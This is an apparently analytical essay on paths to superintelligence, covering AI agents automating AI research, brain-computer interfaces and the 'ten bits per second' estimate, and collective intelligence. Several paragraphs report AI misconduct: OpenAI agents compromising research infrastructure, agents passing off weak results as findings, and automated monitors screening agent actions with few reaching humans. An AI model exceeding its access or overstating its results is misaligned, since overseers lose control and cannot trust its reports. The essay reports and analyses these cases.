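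Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), working outside the companies, tested agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. It had six days, $3,000 of model credit, further credit for experiments, and web access, but it could not look up the original findings because they were not yet public. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

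The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The papers did better on originality, scoring 3 and 2 out of 4, and the agents' first ideas closely resembled those of the human authors. But the agents tested these ideas on small hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They abandoned their most ambitious targets within ten hours and finished with more than half the credit unspent. Their own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the trials with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same failures appeared.

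Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written what they read, and companies have since released stronger models. Still, the result supports the premise that people and machines contribute different things, since the agents could carry out research but could not tell when it was going badly enough to start again. The experiment did not test how well a person and an agent would do together, because an agent worked alone on a question that humans had worked on separately.

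Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took what turned out to be a detour. Various Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step, and another Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the human's choice was better. The best model's proposal was judged better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. But Anthropic had chosen these moments because the human had done badly. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's move was already strong, the models' proposals were judged better only about 20 per cent of the time. A model's second opinion would therefore help a researcher who is going wrong, but it would mostly mislead her if her direction was already good, so she has to know which is the case to benefit from it.

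Anthropic reports a much smaller human role in AI safety research. In April 2026 it gave a team of Claude agents the problem of how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97 per cent. Their work took 800 hours of combined running time and cost about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, however, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

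Anthropic calls automated weak-to-strong research an open-ended project, whereas Kirgis and colleagues list it among tasks with automatic scoring. The disagreement matters because agents can beat researchers by a wide margin when they are given a score to raise. They do much worse when they must also decide what would count as an answer, so this is where humans now contribute.

### Training a partner or a replacement

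The premise that collaboration improves when developers aim at it is plausible, since aiming at coding worked. But the companies' published measurements mostly reward models for needing less human involvement. Anthropic counts a coding session as a success only if Claude clearly finished the user's task without needing corrections. On Epoch AI's scale, a system that discusses every decision with its user stays at level 3, however good the resulting research, and reaches the top level only when it works without the user. A laboratory that trains its models to raise such scores is working towards autonomy. A test of co-improvement would compare what a person and a model achieve together against the best that either achieves alone, and check whether the person had become a better researcher.

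Weston and Foerster describe a two-way process in which people's ability and understanding grow too, but that growth is harder to find in the data. Some of Anthropic's employees describe losses. One missed the small favors that colleagues used to ask of each other, now that Claude does them faster. Another wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." OpenAI reports that fewer researchers now come to the office hours where its teams used to help with experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. OpenAI counts this as a bottleneck removed and may be right, but researchers also learned from one another in those sessions. A few remarks and an attendance record cannot show whether researchers understand more or less than before, but they do show that rising output alone is not enough to tell.

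### How much faster

The best outside evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Lorica adds that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation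 includes models from other companies.

Anthropic's staff told METR that the gain came mainly from AI assisting people and much less from AI working by itself, according to passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This supports Weston and Foerster's claim that joint research speeds up progress. It does not show that the joint route is better than an autonomous one, because nobody has an autonomous researcher to compare it with. METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, and a doubling there is little evidence of whether anyone is closer to the next paradigm shift.

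Employees' estimates are much higher. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as without AI. The Indian Express reports that by the autumn, users of the company's best internal model put the figure at around twelve times. These estimates use a different baseline from METR's, which compared Anthropic with its own recent past, when staff already had AI help. Self-reports are also poor evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised the company's use of a staff survey, citing the survey's small sample, its framing, and earlier METR research that found people judge such gains badly.

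Counting code avoids the survey problem but can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says this almost certainly overstates their gain in productivity. From this increase, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) concludes that, on standard economic assumptions and if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

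### Whether people in the loop can steer

Weston and Foerster argue that an autonomous system may pursue a badly specified goal, such as a version of "solving AI" that ignores what humans need, and that people who work on each step can notice and correct this. Their ability to do so depends on how much of the work they see. Mint reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, which passed about 50 of them to humans. People at Anthropic still choose the goals and read much of the code, but human review has become a bottleneck, and automated systems do most of the monitoring.

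People can also steer AI research by pausing or restricting it. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down part of its training system, restored it under tighter restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. The people in charge could intervene, but only after the damage had been done. In August, OpenAI placed further restrictions on its Astra model because of its possible hacking abilities. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power used by Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in a week, but other models took up about 85 per cent of what was freed. OpenAI published these figures on the same weekend that its chief scientist called for the industry to slow down (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

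To steer AI research, people also need to agree on how much AI has already accelerated it. Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for the risk that AI will accelerate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

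Another promised benefit is that joint research adds to "the collective knowledge of humanity" at each step. Weston and Foerster want open, reproducible science, with secrecy only where misuse requires it. Joint research in 2026 is much less open. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. The concern about speeding up other developers is a serious safety argument, but it conflicts with the openness that was supposed to let everyone share in the gains. Any increase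 in people's capabilities from joint research currently goes mostly to those who work for a few companies.

### Jack Clark's objection

In issue 437 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's co-founders, called co-improvement a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve. He asked whether Weston and Foerster were "just grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist" and turning their anxiety about automated research into a position paper, and answered "Perhaps."

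He did not explain why such a world is unlikely, but competition would work against it. If AI can soon do research without people, a company that keeps them in every step will be slower and pay more than one that does not, so it will be under pressure to drop them, whatever its researchers prefer. Anthropic's June report, which Jack Clark co-wrote, provides some of the evidence. It describes the human role as narrowing at each step of AI development and suggests that "research taste", the sense of which problems and results matter, may be another skill that AI lacks at first and later acquires.

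One reply is that the objection assumes too smooth a path to full automation. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes this case in *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on his site Interconnects. He accepts that models have become central to building their successors, but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than explosive. Agents are good at raising one score, he argues, while the best researchers make many ideas work together without harming what the model already does well. When he was a doctoral student, there was great excitement about "AutoML", software that would search for better model designs automatically, but it never changed his job.

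Adding more agents does not remove the problem, in Lambert's view, because copies of similar models tend to come up with similar solutions. People also have to direct the agents. A researcher can usefully run three or four at once, some people can manage 30 or 40, and few could think of 300 tasks a day. Lambert cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. If agents made 80 per cent of research ten times faster, research as a whole would go about 3.6 times as fast, and even infinitely fast agents could make it at most five times as fast. People also decide which projects get scarce computing power, and Lambert doubts that a company would leave billions of dollars' worth of it entirely to machines.

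METR's findings count somewhat against this argument. Its staff saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next twelve months, but they were not confident, because they had changed their minds several times as they learned more. Anthropic also disputes how much the hardest part matters, arguing that paradigm shifts come years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. But Lambert predicted this kind of improvement in well-specified tasks, and one doubling of pace does not show that the pace will double again.

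Jack Clark's doubt therefore looks too strong for the near future. In his own company's report, the most likely course is that AI development becomes substantially automated while people set directions and judge results, and the report describes these people as partnering with AI. They would do less than in the partnership Weston and Foerster propose, where people work on every activity in their list. The partnership may also be brief. The share of work that Claude leads grew from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, and Lambert himself expects the era of friction to last only "a few years".

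### Necessary in what sense

Weston and Foerster write that AI will in the long run surpass humans "in all task metrics, and by a large margin", and they do not claim that the partnership will always produce better research. They expect successful co-improvement, like self-improvement, to end in a superintelligent system that can improve itself. Yet they envision humans as "always a necessary, but maximally augmented, part" of every kind of decision-making.

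These statements conflict if "necessary" means that decisions would be worse without people. A system that far outperforms humans at every task, including judging research, doesn't need their judgement to do those tasks well. Weston and Foerster could answer that task metrics leave something out, such as what people want, which nobody else can decide for them. But that would give people a say in the aims of research without giving them any particular role in experiments or error analysis.

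The conflict disappears if "necessary" means required by a rule. A company cannot merge with another until its shareholders approve, even if they add nothing to the analysis, because the law requires their consent. A rule could make people necessary to AI research in the same way. Someone would have to enforce it, and better research collaboration does not provide an enforcer. Weston and Foerster also say the joint route leads to a system that could carry on without human partners, so keeping the rule would mean giving up more as their programme succeeded.

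Their proposal is easier to defend as a plan for the transition. People who build the self-improving system step by step, with AI's help, have more chances to make it safe than people who hand over the work at the start. This is true even if humans later contribute nothing, as long as the safeguards are ready by then. Anthropic's figures for one week in July 2026 give a rough idea of the effort going into safeguards. About 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work, as did about 12 per cent of the part used for AI-driven research. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure, since safety research can take a lot of people's time without needing much computing power.

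## Merging through brain-computer interfaces

In joint research, people and AI systems remain separate, so a company can drop the people once they no longer improve the work. Advocates of merger hope to prevent this by making the machine part of the person, so that any improvement in the machine also makes the person more capable. Most expect to use a brain-computer interface, a device that passes signals directly between a brain and a computer. Their plan works only if a faster connection would make a person think better, and if engineers can build one before machines far surpass human thinking.

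### Three arguments for merging

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that human thinking would become mostly non-biological. He expected microscopic robots to enter the brain through its capillaries and communicate with its neurons. He reasoned that the brain's own capacity is more or less fixed, while the machine part would at least double in power every year and so would eventually do most of the thinking. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he still expected this, and predicted that the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, would connect to computers in the cloud during the 2030s and that human intelligence would expand a millionfold by 2045.

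If the machine part starts at a thousandth of the brain's capacity and doubles every year, it matches the brain after about ten years and is a thousand times larger after twenty. But this growth doesn't show that the two parts form one thinker. Someone who replaces her laptop every few years also gains computing power while her brain stays the same, and nobody concludes that her mind is growing at that rate. Kurzweil's link would have to do something that a screen and keyboard cannot in order to join the brain and the machine into one thinker.

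In 2018, Elon Musk said the long-term purpose of Neuralink, the implant company he co-founded, is a high-bandwidth interface that would let people be "symbiotic with AI" (quoted in Zheng and Meister, 2024, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*). He sees the body as the obstacle. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he said. "It's just too slow."

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued from the danger of conflict. Altman, in *The Merge*, an essay from 2017, took it as certain that people would build superhuman AI unless they destroyed themselves first. If two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, he wrote, they will come into conflict, so a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative he saw was for humans to be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then has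 nothing more to do.)

Altman's conclusion follows only if merging turns the two parties into one, but he used the word very broadly. People could plug electrodes into their brains, he wrote, or "just become really close friends with a chatbot". He thought the merge had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He was probably right in this broad sense, but it makes the claim much weaker. Close friends are still two parties, and they can both want something only one can have. Altman also described how hard he found it to resist what the algorithms pushed him to do, which sounds more like parasitism than mutualism. Electrodes might join the parties more closely, but they would not give an AI system good aims.

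### The bandwidth argument

Musk's argument is the easiest to state exactly. Engineers measure information in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. Let *s* be the rate at which a person forms thoughts worth sending to a machine, and *c* the rate at which her channel can carry them. Her thoughts cannot arrive faster than she forms them or faster than the channel carries them, so the best possible rate is

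*r* = min(*s*, *c*).

Musk's argument depends on three premises. The first is that people's *s* is far above the *c* of their mouths and fingers. The second is that an implant can raise *c* by a large factor. The third is that with a high enough *r*, a person and an AI system could think together as equals, because the AI system is already fast enough.

The value of *s* matters most. If a person forms thoughts at 1,000 bits per second and speaks at 10, a perfect implant would let her communicate a hundred times faster, but if she also forms them at 10, it would not make her any faster. Similarly, sending data into a brain faster helps only up to the rate at which the brain can use it.

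### Bostrom's objections

In the second chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubted that healthy people would use brain-computer interfaces widely any time soon. His first reason was that electrodes implanted in the brain can cause infections, bleeding and cognitive decline, and can shift out of place. In one study, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than controls on verbal fluency, selective attention, colour naming and verbal memory. A severely disabled patient may accept such risks, but Bostrom thought a healthy volunteer would want "some very substantial enhancement of normal functionality" in return.

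He doubted that implants could offer one, because a computer outside the body can do most of what they might do for a healthy person, more cheaply and safely. We don't have to "plug a fiber optic cable into our brains" to use the internet. An interviewee in the University of Pennsylvania's *What are the main challenges in connecting brains to devices?* makes the same argument about chess: a player who wants to win can have a computer suggest good moves without having it implanted.

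Bostrom's deepest objection is that sending more data to the brain would do little to speed up thinking and learning unless engineers also upgraded the neural machinery that interprets it. The retina already sends nearly 10 million bits per second, and the visual cortex is highly adapted to making sense of them. Because the interpreting machinery includes almost all of the brain, upgrading it would require a "whole brain prosthesis", which Bostrom considered equivalent to artificial general intelligence. He argued that anyone who could build one would not need to implant it, since it could run just as well outside the skull.

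Bostrom's last objection is that brains don't store information in a common format, as programs that exchange files do. Each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, and probably spreads them over patterns in very many neurons. He therefore thought it infeasible to download large amounts of knowledge from one brain to another. An AI system connected to a brain would likewise have to learn from scratch how that brain represents ideas.

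The objection about surgical risk may weaken as devices improve, but the objection that simpler alternatives exist has become stronger, because people in 2026 can ask an AI system for help by talking to it. The step from better neural machinery to a whole artificial brain seems too quick, because engineers might learn to replace or extend some functions of the brain before others. For a while, a hybrid could then outperform both an unaided person and a machine, though Bostrom's reasoning does suggest that this period would end once machines could perform the remaining functions.

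Bostrom also considered the best reply to the problem of codes, which is that the brain can rewire itself through experience. An infant's brain learns to interpret signals from the eyes and ears, so an adult's might learn to interpret signals from an implant. But Bostrom asked why a brain that can find patterns in a new stream of data would need an implant, when it could receive the data through the eyes or ears. To answer him, a defender of implants would need an example of something people learn better through an implant than through their senses.

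*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) considers whether brain-computer interfaces could help people acquire physical skills, and finds only a partial case. Electrical stimulation might speed up learning by guiding plasticity and giving richer feedback. Uploading a finished skill is much harder, because a pattern of activity copied from one pianist's cortex would have to fit the recipient's hands, muscles, senses and habits of correcting errors, and that fit comes from practice. Jiang leaves open whether an interface could write facts or abstract ideas into a brain, which would matter more for superintelligence than piano playing.

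### Ten bits per second

While Bostrom was mainly concerned with information entering the brain, Zheng and Meister estimate the brain's output at about 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that one can think of the figure as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second.

Their simplest example is an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word, she types ten characters a second. There are dozens of keys, but English is so predictable that each new character carries only about one bit of information on average. Her rate is therefore

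2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Zheng and Meister ignore how hard a typist strikes each key, because it doesn't affect the text. They support their low estimate of the information in each character by noting that expert typists slow down sharply when typing random letters.

Slow fingers don't fully explain the low rate. An English speaker talking at a comfortable 160 words a minute conveys about 13 bits per second by the same method. Zheng and Meister also used blindfolded speedcubing to separate perception from movement. The competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so recognising one of them takes 65 bits. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, the competitor spent about 5.5 seconds on inspection, which gives 11.8 bits per second. Inspection took nearly as long as turning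 the cube, but it should have taken far less time if his hands had been the main limit.

Memory contests give similar results. One champion memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second. Another memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second.

The figure of 10 bits per second is accurate only to an order of magnitude. The rates that Zheng and Meister collected range from about 5 for memorising digits to as much as 50 for recognising objects. They calculate 13 for speech, while a study of 17 languages found 39, so the method of counting alone can change a result threefold. An error of that size matters little here, because a person who thinks at 40 bits per second and speaks at 13 could gain only a factor of three from a perfect implant, and Musk needs a gain of thousands or millions to keep up with AI.

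At the estimated 10 bits per second, a person who never slept would process about 25 billion bits, or roughly 3 gigabytes, in 80 years (about 2.5 billion seconds). Zheng and Meister calculate just under 4 gigabytes for 100 years. A home internet connection of 100 megabits per second could transfer the 3 gigabytes in about four minutes. This total measures what a person could deliberately take in or choose, not the brain's physical capacity. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's synapses could store at most 50 terabytes, more than ten thousand times as much.

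"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" concludes that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and that he "could just use a telephone". The paper calls the belief that the brain could communicate faster "the Musk illusion". At that rate, a person can do any one of about a thousand things in the next second, and because each is possible, she feels as if she could do them all at once.

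### Replies to the estimate

The most obvious gap in the evidence is that it comes from behaviour. Measurements of typing and card tricks would miss a much faster inner stream of plans and ideas if it never reached people's hands or mouths. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist whom Zimmer (2024) interviewed for the *New York Times*, noted that the estimate also omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks and memories. People have no need to share the unconscious signals that control balance with an AI system.

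Zheng and Meister give two examples as evidence that thinking itself is slow. In the game of Twenty Questions, one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with 20 yes-or-no questions. If the guesser usually wins, the thinker was choosing from about a million possibilities (2²⁰) in a few seconds, a rate of 10 bits per second or less. Chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although examining them all at once would be a great advantage. Neither example rules out fast unconscious processing, which might, for instance, select the few moves a grandmaster consciously considers.

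Jiang, too, thinks the size of any hidden stream is an open question, but gives a biological reason to doubt that it is very fast. Mammals' brains differ several thousandfold in volume, yet their rhythms have similar frequencies. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that muscles may determine these frequencies. Muscle proteins are much the same across mammals, so commands have to reach the muscles within similar windows of time, whatever the size of the brain. A brain that evolved to control a body may have had no use for intentions that form a thousand times faster than the body can act. This is a plausible guess, but nobody has measured it.

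Even if the hidden stream exists, reading it might not help a person express herself. Jiang distinguishes three quantities that people tend to confuse: how many signals an interface can record, how many brain states a computer can tell apart in those signals, and how much the person can confirm as her intended meaning. Each can grow without the next growing in proportion. A decoder may detect a word she considered and rejected, or a movement she was about to make but stopped. If the device sends everything it detects, the machine receives a lot of information about her, but she hasn't decided to say most of it. If she has to approve each message, the output slows to the speed of her decisions.

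In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, who heads the implant maker Paradromics, accepts a rate of 10 to 50 bits per second but still wants implants that carry far more. His first reason is technical. An implant has to record in detail to recover a simple intention, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. His other reason is the user's experience. He imagines a game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision. A voice could tell a paralysed player "cat" and a robot could take the shot, but the player would miss most of what makes the game worth playing.

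That is a good argument for building richer implants for patients, but it does not support Musk's argument. Angle writes that more sensory input is unlikely to raise people's cognitive throughput, because the senses already supply far more than anyone can use. His agreement on this point carries some weight because he sells implants and had good reason to dispute it.

A better defence of merger would be that a person might need only a few bits to direct an enormous amount of machine thinking at her natural pace. Ten bits, for example, are enough to choose one plan out of a thousand. But she could also do this by using a screen and her voice. Choosing among plans also makes her more like the head of an organisation than half of a single mind, and she could choose well only if she understood the plans.

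### What interfaces do in 2026

Brain implants have let paralysed people write, speak and control computers, though mostly still more slowly than able-bodied people. In January 2024, Neuralink implanted its device in its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders and uses it to move a cursor. Some of the device's electrode threads later pulled back from his brain, and Neuralink changed its software to make up for the lost signals. The company reported 21 trial participants in January 2026, up from 12 the previous September.

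*Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured how quickly people could hit targets on a screen with a BCI headband and with a mouse. Paradromics (2026) has published a benchmark of its implant that it ran before its planned study in patients.

| Channel | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Expert typing | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Mouse, hitting targets | 4.8 to 6.4 | *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* |
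| Headband, hitting targets | 0.3 to 0.5 | The same |
| Implant, handwriting the patient intends (2021) | 1.5 | Zheng and Meister |
| Implant, attempted speech (2023) | About 5 | Calculated from 62 words a minute in Zheng and Meister |
| Neuralink implant, moving a cursor (2024) | 8 | The company's own report |
| Paradromics implant, benchmark without patients | Over 200 | Paradromics |

The tasks differ, so the rates are only roughly comparable. The figure for attempted speech also overstates the decoder's performance, because it got about one word in four wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. A team at the University of California, Davis reported 97.5 per cent accuracy in 2024 with a patient who conversed at about 32 words a minute. Neuralink's engineers scored about 10 bits per second with an ordinary mouse on the test where Arbaugh reached 8.

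No patient in the table exceeds 10 bits per second. This fits Zheng and Meister's prediction but does not confirm it, since the equipment may still be limiting the patients. Devices like the one Paradromics is developing could test the prediction. The company's benchmark measures how quickly a computer can tell brain signals apart, and that rate rises as the implant uses more channels. If patients' chosen output also keeps rising with more channels, well past 50 bits per second, that would be strong evidence against the prediction. If their output levels off while the equipment has capacity to spare, the limit is probably in the person.

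Merge Labs, a startup named for the idea, has the most ambitious published aims. According to Gend's *OpenAI's Investment in Merge Labs Enhances Human Potential*, the company says it wants to increase bandwidth and brain coverage "by orders of magnitude" with methods much less invasive than implanted electrodes, and to make them broadly accessible. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced in January that OpenAI was joining the startup's first funding round. Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded Merge Labs in a personal capacity with the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman and two other entrepreneurs. OpenAI did not say how much it was investing. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) reports that the whole round was $252 million according to Bloomberg and $250 million according to a TechCrunch source.

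OpenAI's announcement contains aims and plans but no measured rates. OpenAI expects AI to interpret what the user intends from "limited and noisy signals". Such prediction can make an interface much faster, as it already does when a phone suggests the next word, but the extra speed comes from the AI's guesses. As the guesses improve, the person has to send less, and it becomes harder to tell whether the person or the AI chose the words.

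### Restoring function and raising intelligence

Almost everything that implants have achieved so far replaces something a patient has lost. In IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A*, the futures researcher Anders Sandberg calls this the technology's "killer app" at present. This kind of success is weak evidence that implants can enhance healthy people. A device that produces 32 words a minute can restore conversation for someone who cannot speak, but it would slow down a healthy person who talks at 160.

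Zheng and Meister doubt that implants are the best route even for many patients. Most paralysed people can hear and speak, so they could control a robot with a few words, and a computer could describe the surroundings to a blind person. They point out that every patient with an earlier eye implant remained legally blind, and that the main makers went out of business while people still had the implants in their eyes. This evidence is now a little dated, because most patients in a trial of a newer retinal implant called PRIMA, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2025, recovered some ability to read. Angle adds that patients want to see faces and move their own limbs, and that a narrator or an AI copilot cannot make this possible.

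To show that an interface makes healthy people more intelligent, an experimenter would have to give the same AI system to two groups of them, one with implants and the other with screens, keyboards and microphones. The implant group would then have to do better at hard problems by enough to justify surgery. If the comparison group had no AI system, the experiment could not separate the implant's effect from the AI's. The most likely gain may come from shorter delays. Someone who could check an idea with a thought, and get an answer before losing her train of thought, might reason better even if only a few bits passed in each direction. It is reasonable to hope for this, but it would be a much smaller gain than keeping pace with a superintelligence.

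### Interfaces against the pace of AI

Brain recording has improved exponentially too. In 2011, the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording estimated that the number of neurons researchers could record at once doubled about every seven years (Musacchio, 2026, *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*). Zheng and Meister put the doubling time for computing power at two years. At those rates, 14 years would multiply the number of recorded neurons by 4 and computing power by 128. Neither increase would raise intelligence in proportion, but the comparison makes it hard to see how the brain's side of the link could catch up through growth alone.

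Implants also take much longer to test and replace than AI models. Neuralink needed more than seven years from its founding to its first patient, whereas Claude's part in Anthropic's research grew sharply within six months. A developer can replace a model on its servers in a day, but someone who wants a better implant has to go back to hospital, as Sandberg points out, and have the old one removed. Jiang lists poor long-term stability, noisy signals and limited coverage of the brain among the unsolved engineering problems. Merge Labs hopes to avoid some of the surgery, and Kurzweil's microscopic robots would avoid all of it, but nobody has yet shown that they can work in a human brain.

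AI might speed up the development of brain-computer interfaces. OpenAI plans to collaborate with Merge Labs on AI models for scientific research, and a much more capable AI system might design interfaces that nobody can build today. But then the powerful AI would arrive before people could merge with it. They would have to get through the most dangerous period without the protection Musk and Altman hoped merging would provide, and could merge afterward only if the AI systems, or whoever controlled them, were willing to help.

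## People and AI systems as one collective intelligence

Some writers expect superintelligence to take the form of a whole society, in which people and machines stay separate but achieve more together than any of them could alone. Unlike proposals to put the machine inside the person, this requires no surgery, and its advocates can point to markets and sciences, through which people already solve problems too large for one mind. Writers still disagree about whether such a society is itself an intelligence with its own aims, and whether it would still need people if most of its members were machines.

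### Metaman and the global brain

In *Metaman* (1993), the writer Gregory Stock argued that trade, transport and communication had joined humanity and its machines into a single living thing, Metaman. Kirkus Reviews' *METAMAN* names the sociologist Herbert Spencer and the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin among the idea's precedents. Stock compared the change to the origin of animals, when single cells became so specialised that they could no longer live without one another. The roboticist Hans Moravec found the comparison convincing. In *Mankind Unified, Transcended*, he summarises Stock's view that Metaman makes most of its decisions subliminally and that its consciousness might be the mass media, which can quickly turn the world's attention to one issue.

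In *The Global Superorganism* (2007), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen tried to turn the metaphor into a model. He describes global society as a living system whose parts are themselves organisms, and its computer network as an embryonic "global brain". *Conceptions of a Global Brain* adds that no individual, organisation or machine controls this network. Stock and Heylighen assign the functions of a nervous system in similar ways.

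| Function | Stock's Metaman | Heylighen's global brain |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Minds, libraries, data banks | Libraries, schools, databases, web pages |
| Signalling | Travellers, post, electronic messages | Communication media, above all the internet |
| Learning | New devices and methods compete, and markets sort them | Scientific discovery, social learning, and web links that strengthen with use |
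| Deciding | Many separate market, political and technical choices | Governments, markets and voters, with growing help from software |

Heylighen wanted the web to learn the way the brain does. Neurons that fire in quick succession become more strongly connected, a rule named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. Similarly, if many people read page B shortly after page A, software would strengthen the link between them, and links that few people used would fade. A program could then answer a question by starting from pages on a few concepts and passing "activation" along the links, with more going down the stronger ones. In a prototype that Heylighen built with Johan Bollen, the words "building", "work" and "paper" brought up "office".

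Online shops and video sites now learn from their users in a similar way, so Heylighen was right that a network can pick up associations that nobody programmed. His larger claim that society is an organism is harder to test. He asks only how useful it is to treat society *as if* it were one individual, and he grants that people, unlike ants, still compete with members of their own group. A useful model should predict things that ordinary economics does not. Heylighen predicted an automated distribution network, an immune system for computers, and a worldwide consensus about values and standards. An economist might have expected the first two simply because computing was getting cheaper. The third prediction is more distinctive, but there is little sign of such a consensus in 2026. Britain has left the European Union, which Heylighen called the most successful attempt at integration across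 nations.

Another way psychologists measure the intelligence of small groups is to give each group many different tasks and check whether its results on some predict its results on the others. This method requires many groups to compare, so it can't be applied to global society, since there is only one. Moravec also saw a danger in having only one. He thought Stock should have mentioned the drawback of relying on a single system, since speculative bubbles and nationwide power failures hint at larger breakdowns that nobody understands well enough to prevent. He wrote that he would trust Metaman more once there were several across the solar system.

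### Loose and tight integration

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that a collective superintelligence could be either loosely or tightly integrated. His example of a loose one is MegaEarth, a planet with our present means of communication and a million times as many people. If one person in 10 billion is a genius of Newton's or Einstein's calibre, a planet of 7 billion people has on average fewer than one at a time, while MegaEarth would have 700,000. Its science would advance very quickly. If its inhabitants then kept improving how they communicate and coordinate, the collective might eventually become a single large mind, and could count as a quality superintelligence as well as a collective one.

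MegaEarth shows that a society can be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition without having a mind of its own. Its 700,000 geniuses would still argue, compete for jobs and want different things. When Stock and Heylighen wrote about Metaman and the global brain, these were also loose collectives, but far smaller. The idea has become more practical because developers can run very large numbers of AI agents, whereas nobody can multiply the human population by a million.

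### A plural intelligence explosion

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that people who fear or hope for one enormous machine mind are looking in the wrong place. All three work partly or wholly outside the usual AI laboratories' alignment teams, on social science, philosophy and design as well as computing, and their argument is mostly historical:

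1. Intelligence comes from the interaction of different perspectives, even within one person's reasoning.
2. Earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, and not from better individual brains.
3. Developers train language models on the record of human communication, so AI continues this sequence.
4. Reasoning models solve hard problems better because they simulate a discussion among several perspectives.
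5. The next leap will therefore come from larger and better organised societies, and these will contain both humans and AI agents.

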